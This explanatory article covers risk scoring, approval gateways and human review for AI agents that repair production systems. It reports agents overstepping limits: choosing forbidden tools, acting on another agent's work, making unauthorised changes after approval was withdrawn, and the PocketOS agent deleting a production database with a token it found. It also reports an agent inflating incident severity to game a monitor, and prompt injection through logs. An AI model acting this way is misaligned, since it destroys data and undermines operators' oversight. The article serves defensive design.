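b = (1/n) Σᵥ σ( Σₖ αₖ [Aᵏ]ᵥₜ )

Here n is the number of services, v is each service in turn, and t is the target, the service the agent wants to change. A is a table of the direct links between services, scaled so that each service's links add up to 1. Multiplying A by itself gives the two-step connections, and multiplying by A once more gives the three-step connections, where the researchers stop. The weights αₖ set how much a connection of k steps counts, and they add up to 1. The curve σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

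Suppose the payment company has only four services. The checkout page calls the payment service, which calls the database and a fraud checker equally. The agent proposes to restart the database. Suppose also that the weights are 0.5 for the target, 0.3 for services one step away and 0.2 for services two steps away. The database has a connection of 0.5. The payment service has 0.15, because only half of its links lead to the database (0.3 × 0.5), and the checkout page, one step further away, has 0.10. The fraud checker doesn't use the database, so it has 0. If the curve turned these into 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.05, the blast radius would be their average, about 0.63.

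The software learns the weights and the curve from past actions. For each action, it checks which services became slower, returned more errors or nearly ran out of capacity in the following 60 seconds. This check catches a restart that cuts off payments but would miss harm that builds slowly.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between actions on the same service, so restarting the payment service and clearing that service's cache would get the same blast radius. In the experiments, each of the 12 possible repairs also had a built-in profile for blast radius and reversibility, which presumably accounts for such differences. A company using only the printed formula would have to add something similar.

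A second model estimates an action's reversibility, ρ, which is the probability that a rollback would succeed within an acceptable time. It learns from records of past rollbacks, and slow ones count for less. The risk is 1 − ρ. The estimate is likely to be weakest for dangerous actions, where a company needs it most, because engineers seldom attempt them and so have few records of undoing them.

**Uncertainty.** Five models, each trained on a different random sample of past incidents, predict the outcome of the repair. Each gives a probability that the repair will solve the problem, solve part of it, or fail or make things worse. The uncertainty is the average distance between the five predictions and their mean:

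u = (1/5) Σₘ ‖fₘ − f̄‖

In this formula, fₘ is one model's set of three probabilities, f̄ is the mean of all five sets, and the double bars stand for Euclidean distance. Suppose four models give the repair an 80% chance of success, a 10% chance of partial success and a 10% chance of failure, while the fifth gives 30%, 10% and 60%. The mean is 70%, 10% and 20%. The first four models are each about 0.14 from the mean and the fifth is about 0.57 from it, so u is about 0.23.

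The measure u is meant to flag situations unlike those in the records, where the models have little relevant data and their predictions tend to differ. It does not measure how dangerous a repair is. If all five models agree that a repair will probably fail, u is still zero. The models can also all be wrong in the same way, because they are trained on the same company's history. If every earlier cache clearing took place on a quiet night, all five might wrongly predict that it is harmless at busy times too.

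Dai and colleagues illustrate the value of these measures with two repairs that might each have a 70% chance of success. Restarting a database has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, compared with 0.10 and 0.98 for clearing a cache. An agent that ranked repairs by chance of success alone would rank the two equally.

The difference is in the 30% of cases where the repair doesn't work. If a rollback is as likely to succeed in those cases as in others, the restart fails and can't be undone 22.5% of the time (0.30 × 0.75). For the cache, the figure is 0.6% (0.30 × 0.02). A failed restart would also disturb about seven times as much of the system.

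### Separate limits or a single score

Dai and colleagues give each of the three measures its own limit and reject a repair that exceeds any of them, rather than combining the measures into one number with one limit. They argue that a single score can't distinguish the database restart from the cache clearing. The chance of success alone can't, but a simple average of the risks would, because the restart is worse in both respects. An average understates the risk when an action is dangerous in one respect and harmless in the others.

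Their own case study is a better example. A network fault cuts off part of a payment service, and the agent considers two repairs.

| Repair | Blast radius | Irreversibility (1 − ρ) | Uncertainty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the service that holds payment data | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Let current connections finish and send new ones elsewhere | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The restart matched the fault best and ranked first under two simpler methods, but it could have corrupted payments in progress and disrupted six other services. It exceeded the 0.55 limit on irreversibility, so the software rejected it and chose the other repair, which ended the incident in 52 seconds. If the company had applied the same limit to the average, the restart would have passed.

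However, it failed by only 0.04, and would have passed with a slightly more optimistic estimate of the rollback. The limits are supposed to change with the state of the system, but the paper gives no formula for setting them. An operator who adopted the method would have to choose the limits, and the outcome of close cases would depend on that choice.

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) uses a single score to judge risk. A language model rates an action between 0 and 1 on several dimensions, and people can correct the ratings. The software then converts the weighted average into a score out of 100. In the paper's sample scheme, an action scoring below 30 goes ahead automatically, one between 30 and 60 gets additional safeguards, and one above 60 goes to a person.

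Suppose an action is scored on four equally weighted dimensions and gets 0.05 on three of them and 0.95 on the fourth, the risk of permanent data loss. Its overall score is 27.5, which the sample scheme approves. To catch such cases, the researchers also calculate how unevenly the risk is spread. This action would have a concentration of about 78 on their scale from 0 to 100, and they recommend looking at the outliers whenever the average is low but one value is high. Their table of sample cut-offs doesn't include that check, so a company that copied only the table would still approve the action.

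For network changes, Bilal and colleagues also suggest a weighted sum:

Risk = w₁ × Blast + w₂ × Novelty + w₃ × (1 − Coverage)

Novelty is how far the change departs from patterns known to be safe, and coverage is how thoroughly tests exercise the settings it touches. A familiar, well-tested change that could affect nearly the whole network might have a blast radius of 0.9, a novelty of 0.05 and a coverage of 0.9. With equal weights, its risk is only 0.35, because familiarity and testing offset the large blast radius. The survey compensates for this by also requiring the change to pass policy and correctness checks, and even a low score cannot override a failed check. For repairs to online services, the researchers use separate conditions, including a maximum number of affected users.

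A single summed score has one threshold, which engineers can adjust more easily than three, and it can catch an action that is moderately bad in every respect. With three separate limits of 0.55, a repair that scored 0.54 on each measure would pass, while one that scored 0.56 on irreversibility and almost nothing on the other two would be flagged. A company could catch both repairs by keeping the separate limits and adding a cap on the total.

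The experimental evidence favours a separate limit for each measure. When Dai and colleagues merged their measures into one, the share of decisions in which an executed repair failed or made matters worse (the false remediation rate) rose from 11.2% to 15.2%. But the merged version also sent less than half as many decisions to people, which probably accounts for some of the extra failures.

All these scores rate an action by its name and target, but the values it uses can matter just as much. Restoring the cache limit to eight gigabytes would fix the payment service, but mistakenly setting it to eight megabytes would leave the cache almost useless and send nearly every query to the database. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed catalogue of repairs doesn't handle actions with adjustable values, such as how many copies of a program to run or which version to restore.

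### How circumstances change the risk

Google's example of draining traffic from a cell shows why an action's risk rating can become outdated within hours. Suppose a region has three cells that can each handle 100 units of traffic. On a quiet morning each carries 50, so when the agent drains one, the other two rise to 75 and customers notice nothing. At the evening peak each carries 80, so the same command pushes the other two to 120 and they start to fail.

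According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, before an agent acts, Google's risk check takes into account software releases in progress, other active incidents, the time of day and the state of the error budget, which is the amount of failure a service may have in a given period before it misses its target. A service that has used most of its budget has less room for a repair that goes wrong.

Checking for other actions in progress is especially important with agents, because several can respond to the same problem at once. In the quiet morning above, two agents could each decide to drain a different cell. Either drain would be safe alone, but together they would leave one cell to carry 150 units, even though each agent's risk rating was correct when it was made. Google's software therefore checks for simultaneous actions and verifies the available capacity before it moves any traffic.

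Circumstances can also make an action less risky. Restarting the payment service normally cuts off customers who are in the middle of paying. If 95% of payments are already failing, a restart interrupts far fewer customers, and waiting for approval does more harm. A company that wrote its list of high-risk actions assuming a healthy service would still require approval for the restart.

Dai and colleagues write blast radius as depending on the state of the system, but they calculate it from a fixed map of services, with no measure of current traffic. Draining a cell would therefore get the same number at noon and at midnight. Changing conditions can affect the risk judgment only through the limits or through the models that predict the outcome, and those models can identify a dangerous peak only if their records contain one. The researchers also warn that the map goes out of date in systems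 where services appear and disappear within minutes.

### The Rogers outage of July 2022

A scoring algorithm at Rogers Communications, a Canadian telecom company, lowered the risk rating of a change that should have stayed rated high-risk, which led to one of the largest telecom failures on record. The rating determined how much checking the change needed. Staff made the change, and no AI agent was involved.

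Rogers was upgrading the core network that served both its mobile and fixed-line customers, in seven phases over several weeks. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultancy's report for Canada's telecom regulator, Rogers rated the first change as high-risk and later ones as medium. Its algorithm lowered a change's risk rating if earlier changes had succeeded, so after five successful phases it rated the sixth as low-risk. Staff therefore didn't have to examine the sixth change more closely, get senior approval or test it in a laboratory.

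At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, staff removed a filter while tidying up the settings on the distribution routers, which pass traffic between customers and the core. The filter had limited how much routing information (directions for reaching other parts of the internet) these routers passed on. Without it, they sent the core routers far more than those could process. Rogers had not set an overload limit on the core routers, and they began to fail within two minutes.

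More than 12 million customers lost service, including hospitals, government offices and the company that runs Canada's main electronic payment system. Many people could not call 9-1-1 because their phones still detected Rogers's working radio masts and so did not switch to another operator's network. Rogers restored service gradually, finishing at 7 a.m. the next day, about 26 hours after the outage began.

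Restoring one filter was hard because Rogers's engineers reached their equipment through the core network that had just failed, and most of them relied on Rogers phones to talk to each other. The company had to send people to the sites and hand out competitors' SIM cards. Staff had also made several changes that night, which made it hard to tell which one to reverse, and they first focused on the core routers, where the symptoms were. They took about 14 hours to find the cause, according to Xona Partners.

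The rating was wrong about the likelihood of failure. Five earlier phases had succeeded, but they involved different changes, and none had tested what would happen without the filter. Even if all the phases had been equally risky, five successes would have been weak evidence that the risk was low. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing, all five would still succeed 59% of the time.

The algorithm's more serious error was to let past success lower the overall rating when the potential impact had not changed. A run of successes can suggest that a change is unlikely to fail, but it doesn't reduce the damage if the change does fail. The core network carried every service Rogers sold in phase six, just as it had in phase one, so a change that could disconnect millions of people was treated as minor. A separate limit on blast radius would have kept the change under review however well the earlier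 phases had gone.

That depends on how the company estimates blast radius. If software learns from past changes, as in the method of Dai and colleagues, a long series of harmless router changes could lead it to predict that such changes affect nobody. The 60-second window might also miss a failure like this one, which took up to two minutes to appear. An engineer with a diagram of the network would have estimated the danger better than a model trained on the previous five phases.

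The estimate of reversibility would have needed similar care. Engineers can restore a filter in moments while the network is running, and a record of past rollbacks would probably have looked excellent. But the estimate needed to reflect whether they could restore the filter after the change had gone wrong and cut off their access.

A mistaken low rating also tends to go uncorrected because it reduces the checks on an action. Because phase six was rated low-risk, nobody had to test it in the laboratory, which was the step most likely to reveal that the rating was wrong. Whether senior approvers would have spotted the problem is less certain, since Rogers already audited the details of its changes and did not flag this one.

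Rogers has since written a new algorithm, most of whose details are confidential. Xona Partners conclude that it would have rated the sixth phase as high-risk, because it treats this type of change as restricted and requires stricter audits and approval from senior technical staff. In effect, Rogers now uses a list of restricted changes as well as a risk score. The algorithm also lowers the risk rating of a change that has passed a laboratory test. Such a test is better evidence than the success of earlier phases because it concerns the change itself, but it helps only if the laboratory resembles the real network. Rogers designed the algorithm after the outage, so it should at least catch that particular change. The consultants say that only experience will show how well it works.

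### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

Staff at Rogers at least had a risk rating they could have questioned. On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud had a worldwide outage after a change that would hardly have looked like a software change.

Google's incident report traces the failure to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, engineers had added code for a new kind of quota check. They released it region by region as a precaution, but the faulty part ran only when it processed a certain kind of policy. No such policy existed yet, so the release finished without running that part. The code didn't handle missing values, and the engineers had not put it behind a switch that would have let them turn it on gradually.

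Two weeks later, somebody added a policy with blank fields to the database that Service Control reads. Quotas apply worldwide, so the database copied the new policy to every region within seconds. Service Control read it, crashed, restarted, read it again and crashed again, in all regions at about the same time.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. Within forty minutes, they had finished switching off the part of the program that used the new policies, and most regions then recovered. In the large region in the central United States, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database. Full recovery in that region took up to two hours and forty minutes.

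The incident report doesn't mention a risk rating for the policy, but Google's procedures required a slow release for the code and allowed the data to go everywhere at once. A list of actions would probably also put new software in a high tier and a new quota policy in a low one. Yet the data caused the outage, because it determined when the faulty code would run.

The two failures would also get different three-part scores. Google's change had a worldwide blast radius but was fairly easy to reverse because engineers had built an off switch in advance. Rogers's change had an enormous blast radius and was very hard to reverse once the network was down. Both would have exceeded a sensible limit on blast radius if the calculation counted every system that would read the changed data or receive the routing information. A map of which programs call one another might not include those systems.

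Human approval alone might not have prevented Google's outage. A reviewer could have noticed the blank fields in the new policy, but would have recognised the danger only if they knew about code released two weeks earlier. Releasing the policy to one region first would have exposed the fault while the others kept working. Google later promised to release such data in stages, with time to detect problems, even when the business wants it to take effect everywhere almost immediately.

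## How approval is enforced in software

Suppose the payment company has rated a database restart as high-risk and wants an engineer to approve it. If the company only writes "ask before restarting the database" in the agent's instructions, and the agent holds a password that lets it restart the database, the agent can still do so without approval. To enforce approval, the company needs to remove that ability, for example by keeping the password in a separate program that uses it only after an engineer approves.

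### How often agents keep to instructions

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested three language models on 200 tasks that gave them a reason to use a forbidden tool. In one, an agent assigned to analyse data received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, telling it to override the access controls and pay an urgent refund. Even when instructions listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, the models chose a forbidden tool in 4% to 37% of tasks, depending on the model. When a separate program removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it, the rate was zero because the model could no longer choose them. The rates with instructions alone probably overestimate how often current agents would choose a forbidden tool, because the test used older models and required them to pick a tool, so they couldn't refuse.

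Newer models keep to their assignments much better. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tested pairs of agents that shared a software release system or a queue of security incidents. Each agent's written assignment covered only its own release or incident, but the software also let it act on the other agent's. When the agents competed for reward and a list of options showed how interfering with the other release would benefit them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did so in 100 runs. However, they mostly objected to the harm rather than to exceeding their assignment, so they might still take an unassigned action that looked harmless.

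AI agents still often exceed their authority in tests modelled on real incidents. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), they did so in 19.2% of delegated tasks. *DelegationBench* (2026), which summarises those results, gives a range of 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and setup. Ordinary work pressures led agents to overstep more often than malicious instructions did. Agents that asked the user first overstepped less often, but an agent that decides for itself when to ask will sometimes not ask.

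### Identity and permissions

An agent often runs under the login of the engineer who started it, so production systems can't distinguish between the two. If the engineer is allowed to restart the database, the agent is too, and the log will show the engineer's name. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require every agent to have its own identity, so that Google's systems can reserve some actions for people and trace each action to the agent that took it.

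Google also gives its agents no standing access to production. An agent gets only the permissions it needs, on demand. At the payment company, the agent could get permission to clear the payment cache when an incident opens and lose that permission when the incident closes.

Kanchi doubts that organisations can fit permissions to individual tasks at scale, because they grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments change by the hour. One way to avoid this problem is to give the agent no passwords. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a design in which the model only proposes actions. A separate program carries out each action only if it receives a signed token for that action. The company can then keep the rules for each task in one place instead of adjusting every agent's access.

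### Google's execution gateway

Google's AI Operator can't run a script on production by itself. It has to go through a gateway called Actus. Suppose AI Operator wants to drain traffic from a failing cell. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the request goes through these steps:

1. Actus gives the agent a registry of available repair tools, such as draining traffic or adding capacity, filtered to suit the situation.
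2. The agent chooses a tool and sends a request called EvaluateAction. Actus fills in the details the command needs and turns the request into a concrete plan.
3. Actus does a dry run, a rehearsal that reports what the plan would change without changing it.
4. It checks that the action addresses an open incident.
5. It checks for other actions in progress at the same time.
6. If the agent asked to act alone (L3) but the risk score is high or production is in an unusual state, Actus lowers the request to L2, holds the plan and asks an engineer to approve it.
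7. Once the plan is running, Actus keeps checking whether the repair has succeeded or failed.

The open-incident check would stop an agent that strayed from its task and tried to restart something that was working. It would not stop the payment agent from restarting the database, because the slow payments are an open incident. The dry run might not reveal the danger either, if it showed that the database would restart but not that customers would lose payments in progress. The request would then reach an engineer only if the risk score was high enough. Planned changes have no incident to justify them, so a company could require an approved change ticket instead.

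Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say whether Actus repeats its checks after an engineer approves a plan. It would need to repeat them, because someone could drain another cell while the request is pending.

Engineers can also stop agents with what Google calls a "Red Button". They can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permissions everywhere. Without L3 permissions, agents can still propose repairs but need approval for each. Pausing helps with a drain that takes several minutes, but not with a command that finishes in seconds. Google also limits how often each agent can act and cuts it off automatically if it gets stuck in a loop. An emergency stop also has to work during a network failure. Engineers at Rogers lost access to their own equipment in the 2022 outage, and would have lost any stop button that relied on the same network.

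A company must also decide what happens when the gateway breaks. Microsoft has published a specification for software that intercepts an agent's actions and allows them, warns about them, denies them or escalates them to a person. It covers "fail-closed" handling, which means blocking an action when the software can't complete its checks. Blocking is sensible for a planned change, but during the payment incident it would also stop the agent from clearing the cache, so engineers would need separate access to clear it themselves.

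Even a working gateway can let through a harmful action that looks routine. Kanchi tested a monitor that blocked every attempt by one agent to act on another's incident. Avoidable missed deadlines fell from 14 or 15 in 40 runs to at most one. But an agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident to take a shared slot from the other agent. The monitor didn't catch this, because each agent was allowed to set its own incident's severity.

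### A closed list of commands

A gateway is easier to build if the agent can request only a few actions. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) don't let the model write commands. Their agent responds to security incidents, so it has to read logs that may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

The model can choose from six actions: block a network address, stop a running program, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account, or run a script the managing software has prepared. It also supplies the target, such as the address to block. The managing software checks that the target has the right form and inserts it into a ready-made command for Linux, Windows or macOS. It then checks that the command uses only permitted programs and contains no characters that could add a second command. An attacker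 who fools the model can still influence the choice of action and target, but can't make the model write a new command.

The researchers simulated three attacks, which produced 54 alerts. The model proposed 41 actions, and the system held all of them for manual approval. In 36 cases, the model correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address. In one, it proposed stopping a program but gave a target in the wrong form, which the software would have rejected. In the other four, it proposed blocking an address when it should have proposed disabling a misused account.

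Koutidis and colleagues count those four mistakes as contained, because blocking an address is on the permitted list. But the attacker could still have used the account from another address, so an engineer would have had to notice the mistake. A check on the form of a target is also limited, because it would accept the address of the payment company's own bank.

For the payment service, the list could include an action that sets the cache limit to at least one gigabyte. The software would then reject the mistaken eight-megabyte limit even if no one noticed it. Longer lists take more work, and Koutidis and colleagues say that patches and configuration rollbacks would need either more permitted commands or human approval.

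### What an approval covers

An approval request should show the engineer the exact command, its target and its predicted effect, because a description such as "Restart the slow component" could refer to the payment program or the database. If the engineer approves, the software must run the command that the engineer saw.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories in which an agent product did something that an approval did not cover. All of the faults have since been fixed. In 12 cases, nothing had changed between the approval and the action. For example, the coding tool Cursor hid some of a command's arguments from the user, and the agent OpenClaw could run an approved command on a different machine. In the other five, the product still accepted the approval after something had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

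To prevent an approval from being used for a different command, a company can tie it to a hash of the approved command, a short code that changes if anyone alters the command. The program that carries out the action recalculates the hash and stops if it differs. In *Agenra* (2026), an approval covers one operation with its exact arguments and works only once. The tokens in *Insuring Every Action* also expire, and they include a hash of the information behind the decision.

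Checking the command alone is not enough. If a colleague takes the other copies of the payment program out of service while a restart request waits, the command still matches the approval, but running it would interrupt payments.

Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service check the approval at the moment it acts. The approval must still be in force, it must cover this exact action, and the facts behind it must still be true. The evidence for all three must come from a single approval. Suppose one engineer approves a rollback while version 7 of the payment settings is live. Somebody then releases version 8, and a second engineer approves a rollback from that version but later withdraws the approval. Software that checked each item separately could combine the first engineer's approval, which is still in force, with the version number from the second engineer's, and go ahead even though no approval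 in force covers a rollback from version 8.

A company can't rely on the agent to notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro told five models that they could make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, then withdrew the approval or altered a condition partway through. When the models weren't told of this, GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When they were told, the numbers fell to one and zero. In most of the runs without a notice, the agent had no way to find out, so disobedience explains little of the difference. Services that checked the approval and conditions themselves refused every unauthorised change, and the checks took less than a millisecond on average.

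When one service grants approvals and another carries out the action, the first can send the approval to the second as a single-use reservation with an expiry time. Withdrawing the approval may not cancel a reservation already issued. The company should therefore keep the expiry time short to limit how long a withdrawn approval can still cause an action.

### Pausing for an answer and granting lasting trust

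AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* explains how to make a workflow wait for a person. In Step Functions, Amazon's service for running tasks in sequence, the workflow issues a token and pauses. An approval program receives the token and shows the request to a reviewer. When the reviewer answers, the program returns the token and reports success or failure, and the workflow continues or takes another path. The reviewer doesn't need credentials for the workflow, because the approval program holds them. The agent must not have them either, or it could approve its own request.

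When nobody answers in time, the fallback that AWS recommends is typically to block the action.

Reviewers who see the same harmless request every night will want the software to remember their answer. AWS calls this form of advance approval a persistent trust grant. The reviewer approves a pattern once, and later actions that match it go ahead without another review.

The wording of the grant therefore matters. An engineer who agrees to always allow clearing the payment cache takes a fairly small risk. But if the engineer agrees to always allow restarts when the agent requests permission to restart the payment program, the agent can later restart the database without approval. AWS advises companies not to issue such "wildcard" grants, since they remove human oversight from a whole class of actions. It recommends limiting each grant to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, and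 ensuring that it can be audited and revoked. Higher-risk actions should not be eligible for these grants, or should need fresh confirmation at set intervals.

Some coding tools reduce interruptions by having a second AI model approve actions on the user's behalf. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this feature in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The approval models allowed 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised.

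In 132 of 143 such actions, the rule the agent broke appeared in neither the user's request nor the information the agent had gathered. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say to delete only that user's own. When the researchers added the missing rules and checked the same actions again, the rate of wrong approvals fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents had the rules from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 reruns.

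Written limits are worth having, but a checker that still approves 8% of forbidden actions is a weak safeguard for a production database. AWS also warns that an attacker could trick a language model into rating an action as low-risk if the model reads the same untrusted text as the agent. It recommends using fixed rules for the final risk classification.

The last part of the system is the log. AWS recommends recording who reviewed each request, when the notification went out, when the reviewer answered, what they decided and whether the request went to someone else. If reviewers regularly approve long plans within three seconds, the company has reason to suspect they aren't reading them. The log should also contain the command that actually ran, so someone can compare it with the approved one. Kanchi's experiments used hash-chained logs, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous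 one, making it hard to alter an old entry unnoticed.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, was interrupted in one of two regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the newspaper, AI tools at AWS had the same permissions as the people using them. Such a change normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers were able to make it without it.

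Amazon replied that user error, not AI, had caused the interruption. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption and had since made peer review mandatory for production access. In a statement to The Decoder, AWS added that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

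The two accounts largely agree that two controls were missing. Kiro's permissions were not limited to its task, so it had an engineer's overly broad access, and no software required a second approval. If AWS normally expected a second approval, as the newspaper reported, it relied on engineers to follow the practice.

Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree about how much the AI contributed. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but that doesn't show an engineer would have chosen to. The newspaper's sources say Kiro made that choice. Neither side explains what happened to Kiro's usual request for authorisation. The engineer may have approved the deletion or turned the requests off. Better permissions would have helped in both cases, but the engineer could have rejected the request only if it was shown.

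Amazon also disputed the Financial Times's account of a second incident, which the newspaper linked to another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't help when a person acts on its bad advice. Fortune (2026) covered a later dispute about outages of Amazon's retail site. According to the Financial Times, an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. In a blog post quoted by Fortune, Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated wiki. A gateway that checked only agents would not have checked the engineer's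 action. Google's gateway applies its capacity checks and rate limits to people as well.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the PocketOS deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes that Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's test environment when it found that some credentials didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

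The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete production data. Railway's programming interface didn't require confirmation, and a single command deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. The next day, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had lost their booking records. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and reconstructed what it could from payment records, calendars and emails.

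The agent carried out the deletion despite instructions not to run destructive commands on the company's code unless the user asked. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's own account. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used an older interface that lacked this protection and deleted the volume immediately. Railway treated the command like a request from any other program with a valid token.

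PocketOS's agent therefore had access far beyond its task, and its deletion request didn't pass through a gateway. A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent decided. A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent couldn't complete it itself. If Railway had asked for the volume's name, for example, the agent could have typed it in. Crane suggests confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message or email.

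Crane and Abdelwahab disagree over whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab says PocketOS's token covered the whole account and that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the website didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where an agent can act but not what it can do there. A token for the test environment should have protected the production database, but a token for managing production web addresses might still have been able to delete the database.

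Crane, citing Railway's documentation, says Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the database, so the agent deleted both. But Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

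Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and to the deletion of backups. This gives customers time to reverse a mistake, but it doesn't add human approval. Railway also offers AI tools a separate connection with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to the projects a user selects. Abdelwahab says an agent can't go rogue through this connection. But an agent that finds a token with broad permissions in a file can still bypass it, as the PocketOS agent did with the protections on Railway's website.

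Cursor's part in the deletion is the least clear. Crane says that Cursor advertises safeguards against destructive commands, but not whether PocketOS had Cursor's approval requests turned on. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when Railway recovered the data.

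## How well people review what AI proposes

When a gateway holds a database restart until an engineer answers, the company's protection depends on the engineer. The most useful measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer rejects. In 2026 experiments, it ranged from about one in seven to about three in four. A reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate, so the better studies also count how many good proposals reviewers reject.

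### Automation bias and loss of skill

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, or without looking for any. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews two decades of experiments and describes two kinds of error. People follow wrong advice, or they miss a problem because the machine didn't report it. An engineer at the payment company would make the first error by approving the pointless database restart, and the second by overlooking the missing cache limit because the agent's report didn't mention it.

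Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. People also check a usually reliable machine less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. An on-call engineer reading an approval request while answering messages from customer support is in that position.

Reviewers can also lose situational awareness, meaning their understanding of what a system is doing and will probably do next. An engineer who spends an hour tracing the slow payments builds that understanding, but one who wakes up to a finished diagnosis has only the agent's summary and has to judge it without that understanding.

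Operators gradually lose skills they don't use. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, plus the job of watching the machine. Even a motivated person can't keep paying attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

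### Experiments with people supervising AI agents

The largest recent test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user for permission before it runs a command. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with it in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

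Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so a low human score supported its argument. The testers also weren't risking their own code, and an engineer responsible for a real payment database would probably review requests more carefully. The decline over a session is more worrying, since people at work get tired too. However, testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked through them faster from the start.

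In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers notice mistakes in work that appears finished. Each of 36 participants completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case in the other two. Participants received instructions warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

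Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Self-described beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

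The programmers were more alert just after a visible failure. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a drop fits the older finding that people relax when a machine appears to be working.

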